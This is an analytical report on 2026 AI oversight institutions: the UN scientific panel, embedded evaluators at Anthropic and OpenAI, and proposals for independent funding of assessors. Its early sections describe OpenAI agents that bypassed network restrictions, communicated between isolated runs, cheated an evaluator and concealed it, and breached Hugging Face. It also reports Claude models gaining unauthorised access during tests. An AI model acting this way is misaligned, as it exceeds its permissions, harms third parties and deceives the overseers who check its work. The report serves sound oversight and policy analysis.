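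The companies had another meeting in Geneva that week. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening an AI for Good Global Commission, with its first session planned for 8 July. The head of Salesforce and the president of Rwanda were to co-chair it, and its members included the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. Executives who can talk to political leaders in a small commission have less reason to answer awkward questions at the Dialogue.

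### A brief on the summer's breach

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, the panel released its first thematic brief. It concerned AI agents (systems that can plan and act by themselves) that OpenAI had been training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. The agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They bypassed restrictions on their network access, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

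The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists as evidence disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and earlier research. The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing work, and it had no right to inspect OpenAI's records or question its engineers. METR's investigation was also limited. OpenAI had engaged METR, and the job did not include a full inquiry into the causes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that METR had said explicitly that its review would be brief and would answer a specific set of questions.

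The panel was fortunate that the agents had broken into another company, because that company had its own records and no obvious wish to protect OpenAI. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the panel would have had only OpenAI's account and whatever OpenAI let METR see.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous system, keep it within limits or shut it down. It discusses the summer incident separately from what more capable agents might do later. The panel concludes that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked in the incident. It is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals that conflict with their instructions and to conceal what they are doing. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but says this uncertainty is no reason to assume that control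 will last.

That is a sound way to arrange the argument, but the publicity was less careful. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident in which several ordinary precautions failed cannot support such a general claim, and most officials will read the press release instead of the brief.

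The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. But the timing made the brief more useful, because two days later the Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security, which Bengio attended. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the panel gave up some credibility for a good deal of salience.

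### Misalignment or misconduct

Neither OpenAI, Hugging Face nor any government seems to have responded publicly to the brief, but critics have. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives a system a fixed goal, blocks the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces the rules weakly. They think the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, which shifted the blame from the company to the model.

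They also object to the brief's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, do not imply a humanlike mind, and describe the results of deliberate corporate choices. But elsewhere it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group. The critics regard a model's written reasoning as merely plausible text, which should not be read as a record of motives.

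The critics have a good case about the wording, since a disclaimer on one page does not excuse the word "willingly" on another. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, a Tech Policy Press essay, had made a similar complaint in July, that the panel's definition of AI left out the people who make it. Still, the critics go too far if they mean that the model's behaviour needs no explanation of its own. Investigators don't have to believe that an agent has a mind to ask which kinds of training make it more likely to hide its actions.

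The two accounts are also more compatible than the critique's title suggests. The critics want courts to hold companies liable, and the panel had already said that liability for advanced AI raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care. To decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care, a court would need to know whether a competent developer should have expected its agents to try to escape. Evidence that training often produces such behaviour would make the harm more foreseeable and weaken the company's defence. A brief on misalignment could therefore help a claimant, though the panel could have said so more plainly.

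### A chair with known views

Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI and is co-president of LawZero, the non-profit developing an alternative to autonomous agents. In the press release for the brief, he said that the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". That may well be true, but it is also the argument for LawZero's research, so a sceptic who trusts Bengio's honesty might still wish that someone else had been quoted.

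How much the chair's views affect the outcome depends on the chair's powers, which differ between the two bodies. Bengio has the final say on the Safety Report. The range of views among its other contributors offers some reassurance. Kapoor, who thinks that institutions will slow AI's effects, was one of the writers. Narayanan, who shares that view, was a senior adviser, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten human survival. However, the report does not claim to represent the views of any contributor, so they commit to less by being listed than the dams commissioners did by signing their report.

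Bengio is one of the UN panel's 40 members, and there is some evidence that Bengio has lost arguments there. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides from May, Glenn (2026) reports Bengio as saying that members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power. According to the slides, both industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics resisted material on loss of control, and the report would mention deception by AI systems but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. This account is second-hand, and Glenn campaigns for UN action on very advanced AI. But if the remark is accurate, Bengio could not dictate the text despite being co-chair.

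The published report falls somewhere between the two positions. Its summary says that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking and that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But most of its chapters cover other topics. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the report put catastrophic risk first, in line with the research interests of prominent members. Their complaint was about the report's emphasis more than its contents. News coverage had a similar emphasis. Le Poidevin's Reuters story began with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm.

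The choice of the first brief is better evidence for the critics. In July the panel listed possible subjects for briefs, starting with the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. It then published one on loss of control, the subject on which Bengio's views are best known. The panel had said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose, and a breach at a leading company was pressing. But the panel has not published how it picks subjects, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members chose the incident for its importance or because it suited the co-chair.

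Anyone who knows enough to lead such a body will have formed opinions, so replacing Bengio with an expert who has none is not realistic. Known views are also easier to allow for than hidden ones. The Health Effects Institute avoided the problem by choosing a lawyer as its chair. The dams commission paired a minister who had approved dams with a vice-chair whom campaigners trusted. Ressa does not balance Bengio in this way. Her main concern is disinformation, which many of Bengio's critics also take seriously, but both co-chairs are alarmed about AI, and people who think the alarm is overdone have no comparable figure in the leadership. A vice-chair from that group would help, as would a rule that co-chairs recuse themselves from any brief that bears on their own organisation's work.

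### Whether the world needs both

The two bodies share a chair, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly. A government should therefore not count agreement between the two bodies as two independent opinions.

The UN says that its panel fills a gap because it is permanent, covers benefits as well as risks, and includes countries that other efforts leave out. In 2024, before the panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued that the world needed two assessments because no single one could meet every demand. Including everyone makes a report take longer and cover more subjects, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out what companies know. They therefore proposed a broad UN assessment, written over several years with governments deeply involved, and a separate annual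 report on advanced AI controlled by independent scientists. The UN could formally request the annual report as a source, but neither assessment would have to wait for the other or bring its findings into line with the other's.

They suggested three possible hosts for the annual report: the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, which is a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. Each had a weakness. The institutes belonged to a small group of friendly and mostly rich countries, the OECD could not easily include China as an equal, and the Science Council depended on funding for individual projects.

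The UN's panel covers a broad range of subjects, as Pouget and colleagues had recommended, but unlike their proposal, it reports every year and does not need governments to approve the text. They had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. There are now two reports by scientists, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's, but none that governments have agreed to, so the United States can dismiss both without contradicting itself.

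The climate panel's deadlock over its timetable makes the UN's choice look better, since an AI report delayed by even one year would describe systems that nobody uses any more. The division of labour between the Safety Report and the UN panel is already breaking down, which is a more serious problem. The Safety Report narrowed its scope to frontier risks so that the UN panel could deal with the rest, but the UN panel's first brief was about a frontier risk. Some overlap is useful if the two reach their conclusions separately, but they may not, because the same person leads both.

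### Evidence by permission

Neither body can make a company disclose anything. Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim Safety Report relied on published sources and could not take in confidential company data. The UN panel's resolution gives it no power to demand such data. Companies that review a draft of the Safety Report can correct its mistakes, but they can also withhold a test result that would change its conclusions.

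The power to compel companies to disclose information might not suit an assessment body. Forty part-time experts would struggle to protect trade secrets or dangerous technical details, and a company facing a legal demand would send lawyers instead of researchers.

Pouget and colleagues suggest putting a trusted intermediary between the companies and the scientists. It would collect test results, deployment figures and records of harm, remove or aggregate sensitive details, and pass the information on to the scientists. Laws could require companies to report certain facts and protect them from some of the legal consequences of doing so. They think government safety institutes might fill this role, although companies may be more guarded with an institute that can also regulate them.

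An intermediary would have been useful even in the summer of 2026, when two companies chose to speak. The panel observed in its brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. If every developer had reported its failures to one intermediary in the same form, the panel could have said whether OpenAI's agents were unusual. Instead, it had one well-documented case and whatever other companies had decided to publish.

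## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 several frontier companies promised to let outsiders work inside them and report what they found. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made Anthropic's promise in an essay urging the industry to slow down. He wanted every frontier company to keep a standing team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to the company's systems and staff similar to an employee's. The team would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Amodei compared these teams to the supervisors who work inside banks, in a passage that *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes in order to attack.

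Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is easier to satisfy than the two executives' promises, because a company could partner with an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

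Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the model alone won't reveal those.

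Anthropic had its own evidence that outside scrutiny helps. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of some 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

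### The evaluators' conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on what such access should involve. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions.

Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No frontier company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them anything that depends on what they find. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.

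The letter would let a company temporarily remove passages from a report, but only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Their access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and include private conversations with staff.

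The signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, who warns of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change the world more slowly. Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, also signed. People who disagree about what evaluators will find still seem able to agree on the terms of their access, which is encouraging for anyone designing a neutral forum. But some signatories have a stake in the result, including the chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit that later reached an agreement with OpenAI, and a member of METR's policy staff.

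The letter is not binding, and the funding condition is the hardest for evaluators to meet on their own. A compulsory levy on the companies could provide the funding.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". In private, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

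The fear is reasonable. METR had disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive (METR, *Updates*). But the proposed measures would weaken the evaluations. An engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision to an evaluator while a colleague sits beside them taking notes. A ban on evaluators working at two companies would also make it harder to compare the companies, which a forum would want to do.

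Companies had more control over an earlier report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, if AI is making a company's research much faster, the public has reason to worry about how soon more dangerous models will arrive, and a competitor would like to know how the company did it. No rule about trade secrets can cleanly separate risk information from intellectual property, so a lot depends on who applies the rule and whether readers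 can tell that a passage has been removed.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that they can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can, however, require redactions of particular passages.

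The first review to appear after the announcement was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026). It relied only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 and did not use this access. The review was done under older terms, and Anthropic could redact any part of it or veto it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

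Anthropic had argued in its report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

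A company with a veto let a non-profit say all this, which counts in favour of both. But even an unused veto affects the published record, because the reviewers know about it. Editorial control also has limits. METR could publish its opinion of the monitoring without redactions, but readers of Anthropic's public report lacked some of the evidence for that opinion because examples were omitted.

On 5 November METR published the first results of its high-access work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time the risk from models speeding up research and development. But METR thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

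One discrepancy concerned how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but still less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was true on Anthropic's central estimate, but people who had read only the public version could not know how close that estimate was to two.

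METR's broader companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

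Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which is better than being told nothing, but they still cannot check the reasoning. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion. The Health Effects Institute solved a similar problem in the 1990s by giving a new team the disputed data in a secure facility. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic has had similar access to the redacted evidence.

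On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, writing that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne pointed out that a good reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it privately.

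Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly about safety, since a company that wants the industry to slow down should not give its rivals a way to speed up. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason to keep the same facts secret. Byrne's suggested confidential route would serve the safety purpose nearly as well as redaction, as long as the committee does not leak. If Anthropic also refuses that route, METR's word will remain the only outside check on the redacted evidence.

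### Whether METR is independent

A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, Gyges argued that METR's statements deserve little trust. Much of the case rests on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside. Gyges believes METR would fail the same test, but doesn't identify any METR assessment that a friendship changed.

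METR's financial ties to AI companies are harder to trace. It takes no cash from them for its services, but it accepts free use of their models, which METR says it puts towards evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges estimates that this use is worth millions of dollars. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone knew the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

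METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If the RAND money was part of that, it made up about a seventh of the total. METR could probably survive the loss of any one grant of that size. It would have much more trouble replacing access to the models, which only the companies can provide.

Gyges also objects that METR is too small. It had about 35 employees, few of whom worked directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employed thousands. Six people can investigate a few chosen questions in depth, as METR did with research speed, but they cannot watch everything that happens at Anthropic, so they fall far short of the continuous supervision that Amodei's comparison with banks implied. The comparison also fails, Gyges argues, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its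 supervisors.

METR's record is the best evidence that outside evaluators can work inside an AI company and still criticize it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone, and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In March 2026, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

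An organisation that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to write like this. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of these reviews, and Gyges could reply that criticising a company's reasoning does it little harm if the verdict is favourable. METR may also have agreed because the conclusions were correct. A better test of METR's independence will come when it thinks a company's model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees.

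Social ties are also hard to avoid, because few people know how to test frontier models and many of them have worked together. One of Anthropic's other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture's consultants may have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's researchers do, but the firm has the kind of commercial relationship that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter warned against. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says that Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

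More evaluators would help only if they differed in outlook. METR studies whether people could lose control of AI, a danger that Anthropic also takes very seriously. Critics who care more about discrimination or lost jobs would learn little from a second group that studied the same risk, even if it had few personal ties to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out shared rules on matters such as publication, conflicts of interest and settling disputes. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers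 worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge.

Before the work began, Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models. They can read the models' raw written reasoning and ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

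The table compares the terms of the three agreements whose conditions are best documented.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risk assessments, including AI's effect on research speed | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to subvert human control |
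| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether they happened and whether findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected conclusions | How they affect conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

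All three agreements allow more to be removed than the AI Evaluator Forum wanted, since much non-public information is neither dangerous nor a trade secret. They also let the evaluator tell readers about the effect of removals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Disclosing the effect gives the company a reason to remove less, because a report full of acknowledged gaps is embarrassing.

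Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds, but OpenAI still has a say in who assesses it. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so at least one body with authority over the company will know what the public version left out.

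The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about the models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Apollo Research had argued in September that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before release. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developers, it could tell the committee but not the public. Delaying publication until the model's release would have protected much of the same commercial interest, although secrecy about unreleased products is normal in business and a permanent ban is simpler to enforce.

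Apollo Research has a team of six and will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and another on testing, internal use and detection. An unusual rule in its agreement bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI's staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim and explain how this limits its conclusions.

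METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It sets its own priorities within that run. In October, METR had already reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's role looks least like an independent assessment. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That is a good sign that it wants to stay independent. But assessing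 a company that considered buying it puts Goodfire in an awkward position, and OpenAI would do better to list it as a safety contractor.

Nobody required OpenAI to admit any of these groups. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms break Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. OpenAI can therefore decline to continue without expelling anyone, and it will decide on the next agreement at about the time Transluce writes its report on the pilot.

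### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

OpenAI's assessors have announced their terms in advance, and an earlier dispute shows why this matters even if the work is sound. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that AI models could not learn the answers. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them, but on 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

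In January 2025, a post on an internet forum drew attention to the acknowledgement and complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Besiroglu said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

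OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set, unseen by OpenAI, to check the results. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had cheated. But a verbal promise was poor reassurance for people who had just discovered a secret arrangement, and some of the mathematicians said they might not have taken part had they known about it.

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested ordinary reasons for the gap, such as OpenAI's use of more computing power and a different selection of problems. These explanations were plausible, but they would have been easier to believe if Epoch had disclosed the previous November who was paying and who could see the answers.

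## Two proposals for independent money: a compulsory levy and an endowment

An evaluator that needs a company's money must negotiate terms with it, as Epoch AI did when it agreed to keep OpenAI's funding secret. Two proposals from 2026 would end this dependence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a law that would require AI companies to pay into a common fund and put someone other than the companies in charge of hiring evaluators. Wallsten proposes that the companies give a research institute an endowment large enough to support it permanently.

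### When banks chose their raters

Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate securities, many of them backed by risky mortgages. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so strict agencies lost business to lenient ones. Investors relied on the ratings, but top-rated securities collapsed along with the housing market.

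This happened without anyone needing to bribe an analyst. The US government had officially designated the agencies, but that did not help because the banks could still choose among them. Licensing AI assessors would have the same weakness if each company could pick the licensed assessor it liked best.

### How the levy would work

A legislature would first have to make the payments compulsory. Each company would then pay a fee in advance, scaled to how much work its systems would give the assessors. A fund administrator would collect the fees. Neither the companies nor the assessors would have any role in governing it, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget.

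A separate oversight body would decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation, a licensed group that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Qualified organisations would bid for each job with a written plan stating the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed. A committee of fixed-term members would judge the bids on competence and security, and compare prices only among those that were good enough. A company could object that the chosen organisation had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

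The administrator would pay the assessor in stages, for example when it finished collecting data and when it delivered its report. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not base payment on whether they were favourable. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a statement of what the assessor had examined, the overall result and its limits. The administrator would also hold a reserve to pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could block.

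If a company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would decide whether it had to. The assessor could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a company might pass by showing only its good results.

Kalkar and colleagues want these assessments to cover much more than catastrophic risk at frontier companies. A model might need an assessment when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when it is used to draft emails. Broader coverage would give critics who worry about present harms a reason to support the fund, but it would also make the fund much larger and harder to run, because each finding would apply only to one version of a system in one kind of use.

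### Precedents for taking the money by law

The main model for the levy is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The law makes public companies and broker-dealers fund the board, and those that refuse face legal action. A company that dislikes the findings therefore cannot cut off the board's income.

This precedent supports only half of the proposal. The fee pays for the body that inspects the auditors, but each public company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would also take away that choice. Two of their other examples come closer. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their products, and they cannot choose a different reviewer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can make a financial firm pay for an independent review and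 can appoint the reviewer itself. Both arrangements depend on a regulator that already has authority over the industry, and AI mostly lacks one.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, is a partial example of independent funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, so it cannot take the money back. Meta also cannot dismiss a member on its own, because the trust holds the members' contracts and its trustees must consent before anyone can end one.

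But spending $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year, would exhaust the trust. Meta added $150 million in 2022 and announced more money in 2026, each time by its own choice. To spend $22 million a year indefinitely while drawing 5% of its capital annually, the trust would have needed about $430 million at the start. An irrevocable gift stops protecting a body from its donor once the body needs more money from that donor.

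### What three state laws require

Three American states passed laws on outside assessment of AI in 2026, but none created a fund of this kind. Illinois went furthest with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not require an independent audit.

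In Illinois, the developer still picks the auditor and pays it directly. The auditor cannot earn a bonus for a clean report, but it can hope for another contract next year. From January 2027, large developers must also pay the state a fee when they file an annual disclosure statement. Illinois has therefore already accepted the principle of charging developers, though it has not used that power to hire the auditors itself.

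The Illinois audit is also narrow. It checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which chiefly requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Since the developer writes the plan, it could commit to little and pass easily. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a critic would learn nothing from the audit about biased hiring software.

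The terms on access are better. The auditor may see unredacted copies of all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. METR and the other evaluators now working inside AI companies had to negotiate such terms for themselves.

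California's SB 813, signed in September, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No company has to hire one. An organisation may take payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the outcome. A company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit as relevant evidence, though the audit does not settle the case. An earlier version would have had a state commission write a minimum standard and an advanced one for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, organisations applying for designation propose their own metrics and methods.

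Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot programme in which a state department can approve up to five verification organisations to assess companies that volunteer. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, says companies that pass gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. An earlier bill contained a nearly identical programme. BABL AI, an AI audit firm, says that bill let companies use a passing assessment in suits over injury or property damage, but not against state enforcement. Researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and advise on whether to make it permanent.

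Under all three laws, a company can choose its own assessor. California's and Connecticut's may give companies more reason to shop around, because a favourable assessment could help them in court. Connecticut's market would resemble the market for credit ratings before 2008, with a handful of officially approved assessors competing for customers.

### An institute that tests nothing

Wallsten's institute would avoid the problem of access by not requesting it. It would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year, at a cost of about $12 million. They would study how companies and governments behave, for example whether countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, or whether publishing safety plans changes what companies do.

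The institute is inspired by the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability in roughly the first fifteen years of the nuclear age. They did not need enriched uranium to do this, and Wallsten thinks scholars of AI strategy likewise do not need model weights and training data. Because the institute would not have access to these, a company could not punish it by withdrawing access.

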